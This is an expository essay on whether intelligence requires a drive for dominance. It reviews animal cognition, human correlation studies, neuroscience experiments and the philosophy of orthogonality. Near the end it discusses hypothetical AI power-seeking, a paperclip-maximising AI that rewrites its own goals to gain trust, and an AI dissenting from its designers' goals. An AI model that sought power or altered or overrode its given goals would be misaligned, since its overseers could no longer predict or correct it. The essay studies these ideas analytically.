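Researchers can compare intelligence more directly by giving different species the same problems. The Primate Cognition Test Battery has 16 tasks, including following hidden food, judging quantities, using a tool and reading human gestures. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave it to three lemur species and compared the results with those of apes and monkeys from earlier studies. The table shows where chimpanzees, whose brains average 368 cubic centimetres, did significantly better than each of the other species. It leaves out the tool-use task because that task is unfair to animals with clumsy hands.

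| Species | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Average group size | Where chimpanzees did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutan | 377 | 1.5 | Tracking objects in space |
| Olive baboon | 167 | 69 | Nothing |
| Long-tailed macaque | 64 | 26 | Tracking objects in space |
| Ruffed lemur | 32 | 24 | Tracking objects in space |
| Ring-tailed lemur | 23 | 14 | Space, quantities, learning from a demonstration |
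| Grey mouse lemur | 1.6 | 1 | Space, causes and effects |

Baboons live in large groups with pronounced hierarchies, while orangutans are mostly solitary, yet neither did clearly better overall on the tests. The baboon result is weak because only five baboons were tested. Chimpanzees did worse than macaques and ring-tailed lemurs on the tasks about other minds, mainly because of one task in which a person repeatedly reached for the cup that hid the food. Fichtel and colleagues suspect that the monkeys and lemurs linked the moving hand with the cup without understanding what the person wanted.

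Fichtel and colleagues also describe a more useful comparison of four closely related macaque species that differ in how tolerant their members are of one another. The species did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the more tolerant ones did better on one social task and on a test of self-control, in which an animal had to skip the middle cup of three. If a drive to dominate were part of intelligence, the less tolerant species should have done better.

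These tests may miss real differences in intelligence. In most tasks an animal chose between two or three cups, so it could win food half or a third of the time by guessing. Some fish and insects can also judge quantities, so a mouse lemur that matches a chimpanzee at choosing the cup with more raisins may still be far worse at finding ways to reach its goals across many kinds of situations. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* argues that there is no single "cognition" on which to compare species.

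### Rank and problem-solving within a species

Fichtel and colleagues recorded whether their ring-tailed and ruffed lemurs had high, middle or low rank, and found that rank did not predict test performance. If rank reflected intelligence, the highest-ranking animals should have solved the most problems. Sex did not predict performance either, although female ring-tailed lemurs dominate males. But the researchers had ranks for only about 40 animals, too few to rule out a modest relationship between rank and performance.

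Even when low-ranking animals do worse, the reason may be social. Drea and Wallen (1999), in *Low-status monkeys "play dumb" when learning in mixed social groups*, taught rhesus monkeys which colour of box contained food. Low-ranking monkeys performed badly when the whole group was together, but as well as the others when separated from the dominant animals. They had learned the rule but did not show it when a dominant monkey could punish them or take the food.

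Low rank can also give an animal more reason to try to solve a problem. In *Innovative problem solving in wild meerkats*, Thornton and Samson (2012) gave meerkats food in containers that the animals had to work out how to open, and subordinate males were the most likely to succeed. Dominant animals can often take what others find, so they may have less need to persist. A link between rank and success, in either direction, may therefore reflect how rank affects an animal's opportunities and motives more than how clever the animal is.

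An animal's rank does not show how much it wanted to rise, just as the status of the men in the field studies did not show how much they wanted it. Psychologists can at least ask people separately how much they want status.

### Whether clever people want power

Psychologists usually measure the wish for power indirectly, through personality questionnaires. Assertiveness, the tendency to speak up and take charge, is one part of extraversion. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined data from more than 160,000 people. Of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use, openness to experience had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.20, followed by neuroticism at −0.09, so the correlation for extraversion as a whole must have been weaker still. Assertiveness could still have a small positive correlation, because sociability, another part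 of extraversion, went with slightly lower intelligence and would partly offset the effect of assertiveness on the overall score.

An assertive person may want to be heard without wanting to control anyone. The "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy comes closer to a ruthless wish for power. *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples to test whether people with these traits tend to be "evil geniuses" or turn to manipulation because they lack ability. It found no consistent relationship between general mental ability and any of the three traits. However, the studies mostly rely on people's descriptions of themselves, which clever manipulators have good reason to falsify.

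Both results are consistent with LeCun's view that the desire for power is largely separate from intelligence. Unlike the animal comparisons, they also provide many examples of individuals who are good at solving problems and report little interest in taking charge.

### Whether clever people get power and wealth

*Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, which covered both who became a leader and how well leaders performed. If both qualities follow the usual bell curve, a person in the more intelligent half of the population has about a 59% chance of being in the upper half for leadership, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was stronger when researchers used other people's impressions of intelligence instead of written tests, which may be partly because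 people assume their leaders are clever.

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used Swedish records, including the tests that young men took for military service. Politicians scored higher on average than the population they represented, even when the researchers compared people from similar family backgrounds.

These findings are compatible with Zador and LeCun's remark that those who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us", because intelligence can be quite helpful to people who want power even if few leaders are among the very smartest. If leadership and intelligence correlate at 0.27, only about 5% of people in the top 1% for leadership will also be in the top 1% for intelligence. Yet the smartest 1% will be about five times as likely to reach the top 1% for leadership as they would be by chance.

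The leadership results are also weak evidence of what leaders want. Voters and colleagues may choose an intelligent person who is reluctant to lead, which would be a case of prestige. Or intelligent people may want power no more than others do but succeed more often when they seek it. In that case, intelligence would help people reach a goal without determining what the goal is, as Pinker describes.

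There is a similar gap between people's intelligence and the wealth they accumulate. In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, Zagorsky (2007) followed 7,403 Americans and found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, after adjusting for other differences. But he found no clear relationship between IQ and total wealth after similar adjustments. Some of these adjustments may have hidden part of intelligence's effect, for example if intelligence helps people get an education that later makes them richer. The study also did not measure how much wealth people wanted, and a person may save little because they have children to support or because they enjoy spending.

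### Why weak correlations do not settle the matter

Some of these human correlations may be too low because the people studied were too similar in intelligence. Suppose intelligence and assertiveness correlate at 0.3 in the whole population. If a researcher studies only students at a selective university, whose intelligence varies half as much, the correlation will fall to about 0.16. Judge and colleagues corrected for this, which raised their estimate from 0.21 to 0.27. But no correction can show what would happen at levels of intelligence no person has reached.

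Like the studies of brain size, the animal evidence includes few independent cases. The great apes together count as little more than one, and elephants and octopuses add two more. Ravens add another, since *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compares them with apes on a similar set of tests. Four or five lineages are enough to show that intelligence can accompany very different social lives, but too few to estimate how strongly intelligence is associated with dominance.

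All of these animals also evolved by natural selection, and their ancestors all competed for food or mates. Even if every clever species had been obsessed with rank, this shared history might have been the cause. A clever species with no interest in rank also would not show what goals an intelligence that had never evolved would have.

A weak correlation among people is good evidence against the constitutive reading, because it means many people are very intelligent but have little drive for dominance. It is much weaker evidence against the instrumental reading, on which an agent seeks power only when power would serve its goals and it has a good chance of getting it. Among people between 1.5 and 2 metres tall, height has no correlation with hitting one's head on a 2.5-metre ceiling, but a person 3 metres tall would hit it constantly. Similarly, if even the cleverest people would probably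 fail to seize power, intelligence might make little difference to whether people try, but it might make a great deal of difference to whether an agent capable enough to succeed would try.

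## Experiments and brain injuries that separate goals from reasoning

Comparisons across species and people show which traits occur together, but not whether changing an animal's goals would change its reasoning. Experimenters can test this by changing a motive directly, for example by making a food disgusting, and then checking whether the animal still knows and learns as much as before. Brain injuries sometimes change motives too, though less precisely.

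### Changing what a reward is worth

A rat may press a lever because it knows that pressing brings food and it wants some, or just because earlier food strengthened a reflex to press whenever the lever is there. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) described a way to tell these apart. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The researchers then used lithium chloride to make some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, until they ate fewer. Other rats had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting pellets, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

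The test produced no pellets, so the rats could not learn during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two facts they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. A rat therefore learns what an action leads to separately from how much the outcome is worth.

The two kinds of learning also seem to depend on partly different brain tissue. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), rats with damage to a region that handles taste learned to press levers and pull chains for food as well as other rats. But after eating their fill of one food, they cut back less than other rats on the action that produced it. This difference appeared only when no food came out during the test, which suggests that the damaged rats knew what the action did but had trouble remembering that the food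 was now worth less to them.

The basic result holds in other species and with milder methods. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, which used fullness instead of illness, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavoured drink they had just had plenty of. But the result does not hold for every action. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that keep pressing out of habit for a pellet they would refuse if offered it. Such a habit can form after about 360 rewarded presses, but rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone had not formed one after about 1,054. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats also ignored a change in the outcome's value after only two or eight training sessions, so ignoring such a change does not always indicate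 a long-established habit.

Rats may also need to experience a reward's new value before they act on it. In earlier work by Balleine and Dickinson, a single bout of illness did not reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted the sugar again, but Rescorla found a reduction even without another taste. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) offer an explanation in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. They trained 16 thirsty rats to earn sugar solution by performing two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The next day, rats that had been made ill straight after the session did less of the second action than rats made ill six hours later, but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action too. Apparently, a new value immediately affects actions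 close to the reward, while more distant actions depend on what the rat remembers of the reward.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes a change in value in the opposite direction, from bad to good. Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would deliver a solution about three times as salty as seawater into their mouths. Another lever came before sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

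After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that mimic severe salt deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day the salt lever appeared with no salt following it, and the rats went straight to it, sniffing and gnawing the metal. They did not approach the sugar lever more than before, or start approaching the lever that predicted nothing. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, they largely lost interest in the salt lever again.

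The rats had learned nothing new about the lever since the day before, and the solution had tasted disgusting every time. Their need for salt had changed, so the same knowledge led to the opposite behaviour. This fits Pinker's separation of reasoning from motivation well. But the rats may have relied on a specialised mechanism, since wild animals often run short of salt and natural selection could have prepared them for it. Robinson and Berridge also note that rats in earlier experiments failed to work out that an action that once produced salt had become worth doing. They suggest that a distinctive cue in front of the animal makes the difference. The forum post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses this apparent conflict with the work on retasting, and the two-action experiment suggests that both results could be right.

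The brain mechanism is less certain. In separate rats, the combination of a need for salt and the salt lever greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens. This region receives dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in seeking rewards. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reported that after dopamine receptors in this region were blocked, rats wanted salt as much as before.

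### Mice without dopamine

Taking away dopamine affects many motives at once. *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995) describes mice genetically altered so that their dopamine cells cannot make dopamine. A few weeks after birth, they hardly moved and stopped feeding. Within minutes of an injection of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, they were moving and eating more than ordinary mice. Palmiter (2008), in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*, reports that untreated mice starve by four weeks of age, and that a daily dose of L-dopa restores activity and feeding for about ten hours.

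A mouse that starves beside its food may not want it, or it may be unable to move properly or to learn that the food is there. To separate these possibilities, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues tested dopamine-deficient mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm (*Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, 2005). They gave some of the mice caffeine, which makes them active without restoring dopamine. According to the accompanying commentary, *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), these mice learned where the food was while their brains contained no dopamine. They showed this on a later day, when L-dopa restored their dopamine and they went to the correct arm. The researchers concluded that mice can like rewards and learn about them without dopamine, but need it to seek them.

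*Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* describes another experiment that supports this reading. Researchers used a virus to restore dopamine signalling to one part of the brain in mice. The mice then learned normally to press a lever for food, and worked as hard as other mice even when each reward took more presses than the last.

These experiments separate goals from reasoning only imperfectly. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* found that these mice began eating about as often as normal mice, even 72 hours after their last dose of L-dopa, though they ate less in total. They were given soft food because they have difficulty eating hard pellets. Some of their apparent lack of appetite may therefore have been trouble with eating. Remembering which way to turn in a maze also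 takes little reasoning, so the experiments do not show that harder thinking would survive too.

### Patients who act only when prompted

A few people with brain injuries have stopped doing most things on their own initiative but can still reason. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who had recovered from poisoning that damaged both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. They had little or no difficulty moving, and their intellect was normal. But they did almost nothing unless someone prompted them, and then they could act much as other people do. In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients with the same inertia and preserved intellect.

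Thinking can stop as well as action. Laplane and Dubois (2001) report in *Auto-Activation Deficit* that patients often say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. Neurologists have several names for this condition, including athymhormia and loss of psychic self-activation. Some patients also count or perform other elaborate rituals, so losing the ordinary reasons for acting evidently does not always remove every urge.

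These cases are few, and the effects on the brain are rarely confined to one area. In seven of the eight patients from 1989, brain scans showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, which has a large role in planning, and two had general shrinkage of the brain. Basal ganglia damage also does not usually cause this loss of initiative and spontaneous thought, which affected 13% of the 240 patients in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*.

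Many patients who lose their drive also have problems with reasoning. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. When he came out of a coma, he didn't speak or start any activity unless someone stimulated him, and he said he felt completely empty. He also had a poor memory and trouble planning and changing strategy. Three years later he was choosing films to watch and going shopping, and he had begun to dream again. Ratings of his lost drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since the assessment at 15 months, but his test scores had changed much less.

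| Test | Typical healthy score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about visual patterns | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Categories completed in card sorting | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |

If low drive had caused LD's difficulties with planning, they should have eased as his drive returned. His largest gain was in producing words, a task that requires the patient to keep himself going, so low drive may have held that score down. Riveros and colleagues compare him with two earlier patients who had smaller injuries. One, with damage low in the globus pallidus (part of the basal ganglia), lost drive but had no trouble with planning. The other, with damage higher up, had trouble with planning but kept normal drive. Together, the two cases are better evidence that drive and planning are separate than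 either case alone, because a single patient might have failed whichever task was harder.

It is less clear that these patients lost desire. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, some people with similar problems know what they want to do and talk readily about their plans, but cannot start. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* suggests that damage to the basal ganglia weakens the signals that the frontal cortex needs to select and begin an action. A person with this damage could still have a goal, but it would never become strong enough to make them act.

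The tests also give the patients goals, which they otherwise lack. An examiner who asks someone to continue a pattern sets the goal and decides when to begin. Intelligence can survive in a person who has hardly any goals of their own, but someone else then has to prompt them to use it.

### High test scores and ruinous decisions

In 1985, the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR. He had been happily married, with two children and a leading place in his community, as *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* recounts. Then surgeons removed a large tumour, and the operation damaged the lower and middle parts of both frontal lobes. His measured intelligence remained well above average, but a business venture bankrupted him. He also lost several jobs, divorced twice and could spend hours deciding where to eat.

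EVR is a difficult case for the definition of intelligence used by Pinker, Zador and LeCun. He had goals and scored well on tests of reasoning, yet he was bad at finding means to his goals in daily life. In later laboratory tests he could think of solutions to social problems and predict their consequences, so he did not simply lack knowledge. Cohen (1999) reports on a man who compulsively borrowed cars after damage to a nearby brain region, and writes that patients with such injuries know that a choice will probably turn out badly but decide as if the consequences did not matter to them.

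Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. He proposed that when people consider an option, they partly re-create the bodily feelings that went with similar choices in the past. Someone who feels a faint dread about a bad investment can reject it before calculating its returns. Without such feelings, a person could go on comparing options for hours, as EVR did over restaurants, because none would feel better than the rest.

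Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested the idea with a gambling game that uses four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per card, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 per card, but every ten cards bring just $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the safer decks. In a 1997 study, their palms began to sweat before they chose from a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it. Patients with damage like EVR's did not sweat in advance, and some of them kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

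Other researchers have found simpler explanations for parts of this result. Maia and McClelland questioned players more closely in 2004 and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so conscious knowledge could have guided them without earlier help from bodily feelings. Fellows and Farah pointed out in 2005 that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players must unlearn an early preference for them. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove these early wins, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble changing course when a reward turns into a loss, which would be a problem with updating values rather than with feeling in general.

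Frontal injuries also differ greatly in their effects. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with a severe penetrating injury who kept his personality and social life during eight years of testing. His difficulties did not show up on standard decision tests, including the gambling game, but appeared when he had to manage several tasks at once. High scores on ordinary tests are therefore weak evidence that someone's practical intelligence is intact. This also weakens the evidence from Laplane's patients, who mostly showed what they could do on problems someone else had set.

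If Damasio is right, his argument is a serious objection to the view that human reasoning is pure calculation. People may need feelings about outcomes to choose well when they have more options than they could work through. But these feelings are about losing money or ruining a marriage, and someone could have all of them without caring who ranks above whom.

### Altering rank in mice and monkeys

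Researchers have also altered dominance itself, mostly in mice. In the standard test, two mice meet head-on in a tube too narrow for them to pass each other, and the one that backs out loses. In 2011, Fei Wang, Hailan Hu and colleagues found that dominant mice had stronger connections between certain cells in the medial prefrontal cortex. Strengthening these connections tended to raise a mouse's rank, and weakening them tended to lower it.

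Six years later Hu's group used light to switch on cells in this region while a mouse was in the tube. Low-ranking mice immediately began to beat opponents that usually beat them, pushing more and giving way less. Some of those that won repeatedly kept a higher rank the next day without stimulation, and they also did better in a contest over a warm spot in a cold cage. In 2022 Padilla-Coreano and colleagues, at a different laboratory, had mice compete for rewards and found that stimulating cells that connect the medial prefrontal cortex to the hypothalamus made the mice more dominant.

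So a mouse can move up a hierarchy within minutes, without growing or learning anything new about its rivals. This is good evidence that rank depends partly on something adjustable in the brain, though not necessarily on a desire for rank. The active cells in Hu's experiments fired during effort, so the light may have made the mice more persistent at whatever they were doing. Tube contests are also a poor test of problem-solving. The prefrontal cortex helps animals plan, so it is an unlikely place to find a drive for dominance separate from reasoning.

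In a classic but crude experiment in 1954, Rosvold, Mirsky and Pribram removed the amygdala, a region involved in fear and in learning what things are worth, from the three highest-ranking males in a group of eight young rhesus monkeys, one after another. Two fell to near the bottom of the hierarchy. The third kept his position, possibly because the monkeys below him did not challenge him or because his injury was different. Three animals were too few to determine the reason.

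Bauman and colleagues did a more careful version in 2006. They damaged the amygdala in two-week-old monkeys, using a toxin that kills cells but spares the fibres passing between them, and let the monkeys grow up with their mothers and regular company. When tested alone, these monkeys were as keen on a favourite food as any others. When six monkeys had to share one container of it, those with damage got to the food later, showed less aggression and ranked lower by every measure.

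The amygdala does more than support competition. In 1997, Málková, Gaffan and Murray tested monkeys with similar damage, using the method that Adams and Dickinson had applied to rats. The monkeys learned visual tasks normally, but after eating their fill of one food they did not properly shift their choices towards another. So the damage that lowers a monkey's rank can also stop it from updating how much it values things, which makes it worse at getting what it wants. The loss of dominance here comes with some loss of practical intelligence, although the likely reason is that the same tissue serves several functions.

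### Testosterone in human volunteers

Pinker, Zador and LeCun all connect the desire to dominate with testosterone. In 2010 Eisenegger and colleagues tested this link by giving women a single dose of testosterone or a placebo, without telling them which, before a bargaining game. In the game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Women who had received testosterone made fairer offers than those who had received the placebo. Women who believed they had received testosterone made less fair offers, whichever they had taken, in line with the common belief that the hormone makes people selfish.

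People may make fair offers to protect their standing, since a refusal is humiliating. A 2016 study by Dreher and colleagues is consistent with this. They gave testosterone to young men who could punish or reward the person who made them an offer, and the hormone made them punish stingy partners more and reward generous ones more. In 2018 Nave and colleagues reported that men who had received testosterone more strongly preferred high-status brands over others of similar quality. Testosterone may therefore increase interest in status, whether a person pursues it by threats or by generosity.

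The effects are not reliable, though. Zethraeus and colleagues gave 200 postmenopausal women testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks and found no effect on fairness, trust or willingness to take risks. In 2020, Geniole and colleagues combined the experiments on aggression and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05, which they could not distinguish from zero.

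The results for reasoning are mixed too. In 2017 Nave and colleagues tested 243 men on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five.) Men who had taken testosterone got fewer right. Knight and colleagues looked for the same effect in three further experiments and found it weak and variable. If dominance were part of intelligence, and testosterone increased the desire for dominance, we might expect a dose to improve performance, but neither group found an improvement. Aleman and colleagues reported in 2004 that a single dose made young women better at mentally rotating shapes, but that is one spatial skill, and the hormone could improve it without making anyone want to dominate more. A single dose is also a small and temporary change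 in an adult whose abilities and ambitions have already developed.

### Foxes bred to be tame

Selective breeding can change motives far more than an injection can. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes on a Siberian farm, choosing only those least fearful and aggressive towards people. After some decades most of the foxes sought human company and wagged their tails at visitors. Hare and colleagues (2005) then tested whether the breeding had affected how well the foxes understood people. An experimenter hid food under one of two containers and pointed to the right one. Young foxes from the tame line used the gesture as well as puppies did, and better than young foxes from a line not bred for tameness.

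Nobody had selected the foxes for this skill. Becoming less fearful and aggressive had not reduced it, and may have improved it by letting them pay attention to the experimenter's hand. That would resemble the better cooperation among tolerant chimpanzees. The untamed foxes may therefore have been just as clever but too nervous to show it.

Lord and colleagues showed in 2019 that Belyaev's foxes came from stock that fur farmers had already bred in captivity for many generations. This matters more for theories of how domestication changes an animal's looks than for the gesture test. A more relevant limit is that Belyaev selected foxes for how they treat people, so a fox that licks a visitor's hand may still fight another fox over food. The gesture test also measures only one skill, following a pointing finger.

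### Shared circuits and motivated reasoning

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa objects to dividing the brain into emotional and reasoning parts. In a 2008 review and later in his book *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, he points out that the amygdala affects what people notice as well as what they fear, and that supposedly rational regions respond to emotion. In one experiment he cites, Gray, Braver and Raichle had people watch pleasant or frightening videos and then hold words or faces in memory. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex depended on the combination of mood and task, so the researchers could not attribute it to either alone. Pessoa concludes that complex behaviour comes from networks of brain regions, many of which are neither emotional nor cognitive.

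The evidence from monkeys with amygdala damage supports his view, as does the evidence from mice that lose movement and appetite together. In a brain, a motive may be hard to remove without disturbing something else. But two abilities can depend on the same tissue and still be distinct. People use their mouths for both eating and speaking, yet someone who cannot swallow may still be able to speak. The salt experiment also shows that a motive can change quite selectively, since the rats reversed their response to one lever without changing their response to the others.

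Motives can also distort the reasoning that serves them. In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez, people dipped a strip of paper in their saliva, supposedly to test for an enzyme deficiency. Those told that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer for it to change and were more likely to test again. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, who reviewed many such results in 1990, argued that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can find a plausible argument for them. More intelligent people should be able to find such arguments more often.

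Dan Kahan and colleagues seemed to confirm this by asking people to interpret a table of numbers. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually read it correctly. When it was about gun control, they did so mainly if the answer suited their politics, and the gap between political sides was widest among the most numerate. But in 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically biased reasoning in a large American sample. It is well established that people's wishes bias their reasoning, but not that this bias is stronger in clever people.

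Bias of this kind is evidence that motives influence reasoning, but poor evidence that reasoning depends on them. Ditto and Lopez's volunteers would have judged the strip better if they had not cared about the result. Kunda's review offers better support for the idea that intelligence needs motives, since it reports that people reason more carefully when they want to be accurate. Careful thought takes effort, and people who want nothing from it have no reason to make the effort. But wanting to be right is reason enough, and someone can want that without wanting to be in charge.

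### Losing one drive and losing all of them

A person who stops caring about rank may still have other reasons to think, such as wanting to feed their children or finish a crossword. Nothing in these experiments suggests that they would do either less well. But no experiment has removed a person's desire for rank without changing anything else and tested how well that person solves a wide range of problems. The nearest cases are monkeys with brain damage that also affects other things, and people who took a hormone for a short time. Stronger evidence that intelligence does not require a drive for dominance comes from the many clever people who report little interest in power.

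Losing nearly all drives, however, can leave an ability intact but unused. Laplane's patients could reason when someone asked them to, but for much of the day they did not reason about anything. A mouse without dopamine could know where the food was and still starve. Whether they count as intelligent depends on whether the word describes what someone can do or what they actually do. Philosophers who argue that a mind needs something at stake would say that the ability alone is not enough.

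Even these patients kept some motivation. Someone who answers an examiner's question must have some inclination to comply, and LD had mild urges to count and check. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes a man, R, who lost much of the brain tissue that researchers associate with emotion, including both amygdalae, and who had severe amnesia but normal intelligence. But the damage largely spared his hypothalamus, brainstem and basal ganglia, which support hunger and other basic drives. No known patient shows what reasoning would be like without any motives, and it is hard to see how anyone could examine such a patient, because the patient would have no reason to reply.

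Injuries in adults are also weak evidence about whether intelligence needs these drives to develop. EVR and LD grew up with ordinary drives, and spent decades learning language and much else because they wanted things. Losing a drive at 26 does not undo that learning. The monkeys that Bauman's group operated on at two weeks old are more informative, because they grew up with less inclination to compete and still learned how to get food. But the group was studying rank, and did not test whether these monkeys became as good as others at solving unfamiliar problems.

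## Philosophical arguments over whether intelligence needs drives of its own

Brain injuries cannot show whether a mind could reason without any motives, so philosophers have tried to answer the question by argument. Some hold that intelligence can serve any goal and has none of its own. Others hold that nothing could think properly without values, or without a body that can be harmed. But a mind that needs values, or even a will to survive, might still not seek rank or wealth.

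### What reason cannot supply

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave Pinker's view its classic form. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that people can use reason to discover facts and work out what follows from them, but that facts alone do not move anyone to act. Suppose the baker learns that the mill closes at noon. She will hurry only if she wants flour. She may change her plans if she works out that the mill has run out or that another road is quicker, but reasoning cannot make her want flour. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes Hume's conclusion: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

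This supports Pinker, because it means that the ability to reason doesn't come with any goal, including dominance. It also means that reasoning alone never leads to action. Someone with no desires would know where the mill was but stay in bed, much as Laplane's patients sat idle until someone prompted them. So on Hume's view, an agent must want something in order to act, but it could want almost anything.

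*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Such a system would use its intelligence to pursue its goals and would not conclude that they were pointless. It would not develop good goals just by becoming smarter, so its designers would have to supply them.

### Two forms of the orthogonality thesis

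The weak form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The strong form is that intelligence and goals vary independently in practice, so we could not infer anything about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is.

The example of a chess program supports the weak form. The program searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions. If a programmer rewrites the scores to favour losing, the same search will look for ways to lose just as effectively. Chess is a narrow skill, but people can also use broader skills for opposite goals. A barrister, for example, can prepare the prosecution's case one month and the defence's the next. Bostrom also argued that the weak form does not depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, a designer might give it a desire strong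 enough to outweigh them.

The weak form is enough to deny that a drive for dominance is an essential part of intelligence, because one possible counterexample would disprove the claim. If 999 of every 1,000 intelligent agents that anyone could build would want to dominate, the remaining one would still be a counterexample, though it should provide little reassurance.

The strong form is easier to attack. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe how an agent's intelligence could lead it to change its final goals. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips needs Alice's help. Her help would gain it ten paperclips, and it promises her a reward that would leave it with three fewer. Once she has helped, the AI does better by keeping the reward, because it then has ten paperclips instead of seven. Alice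 can foresee this, so she refuses, and the AI gets nothing. But suppose the AI can visibly rewrite its goals so that breaking a promise counts as much as losing five paperclips. Cheating is then worth five to it and keeping its promise is worth seven, so Alice can trust it and helps. The AI ends up with seven more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal.

A less intelligent AI might not see the advantage of changing its goals, so here an AI's goals depend on its intelligence. The pressure towards particular goals comes from competition, as in the models of animal contests. Miller and colleagues expect such changes to go furthest among many evenly matched AIs that barely survive. These AIs might all end up with nearly the same goals, shaped by the need to influence one another. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals. Miller and colleagues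 therefore regard their examples as evidence that orthogonality does not hold in every environment, though it may hold in some.

### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

Some philosophers think Hume was wrong to say that reason cannot judge final goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Monday. He has his facts right, yet he seems to be making a mistake. If so, a good enough reasoner might reject some final goals as well as some plans.

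The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a related objection to Bostrom. They argue that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity in every field should also be able to ask whether paperclips are worth making. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström replies that skill at achieving goals is all the AI needs to fill the world with paperclips. It may also be able to reflect on its final goal, but it needs some standard to judge that goal by. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI deciding whether to switch from paperclips to thumbtacks would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep the goal it has.

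Part of this disagreement is about what to call intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* proposes counting the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, and describes a possible AI that could dissent from its designers' goals. Pinker's argument fails on that definition, because being smart would involve wanting some things and not others. But good judgement about goals seems unlikely to favour ruling over other people for its own sake. Most philosophers who think people can use reason to criticise desires would expect them to criticise that one. So rejecting Hume's view gives little support to the claim that intelligence needs a drive for dominance, and may even count against it.

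### Heylighen's argument from relevance

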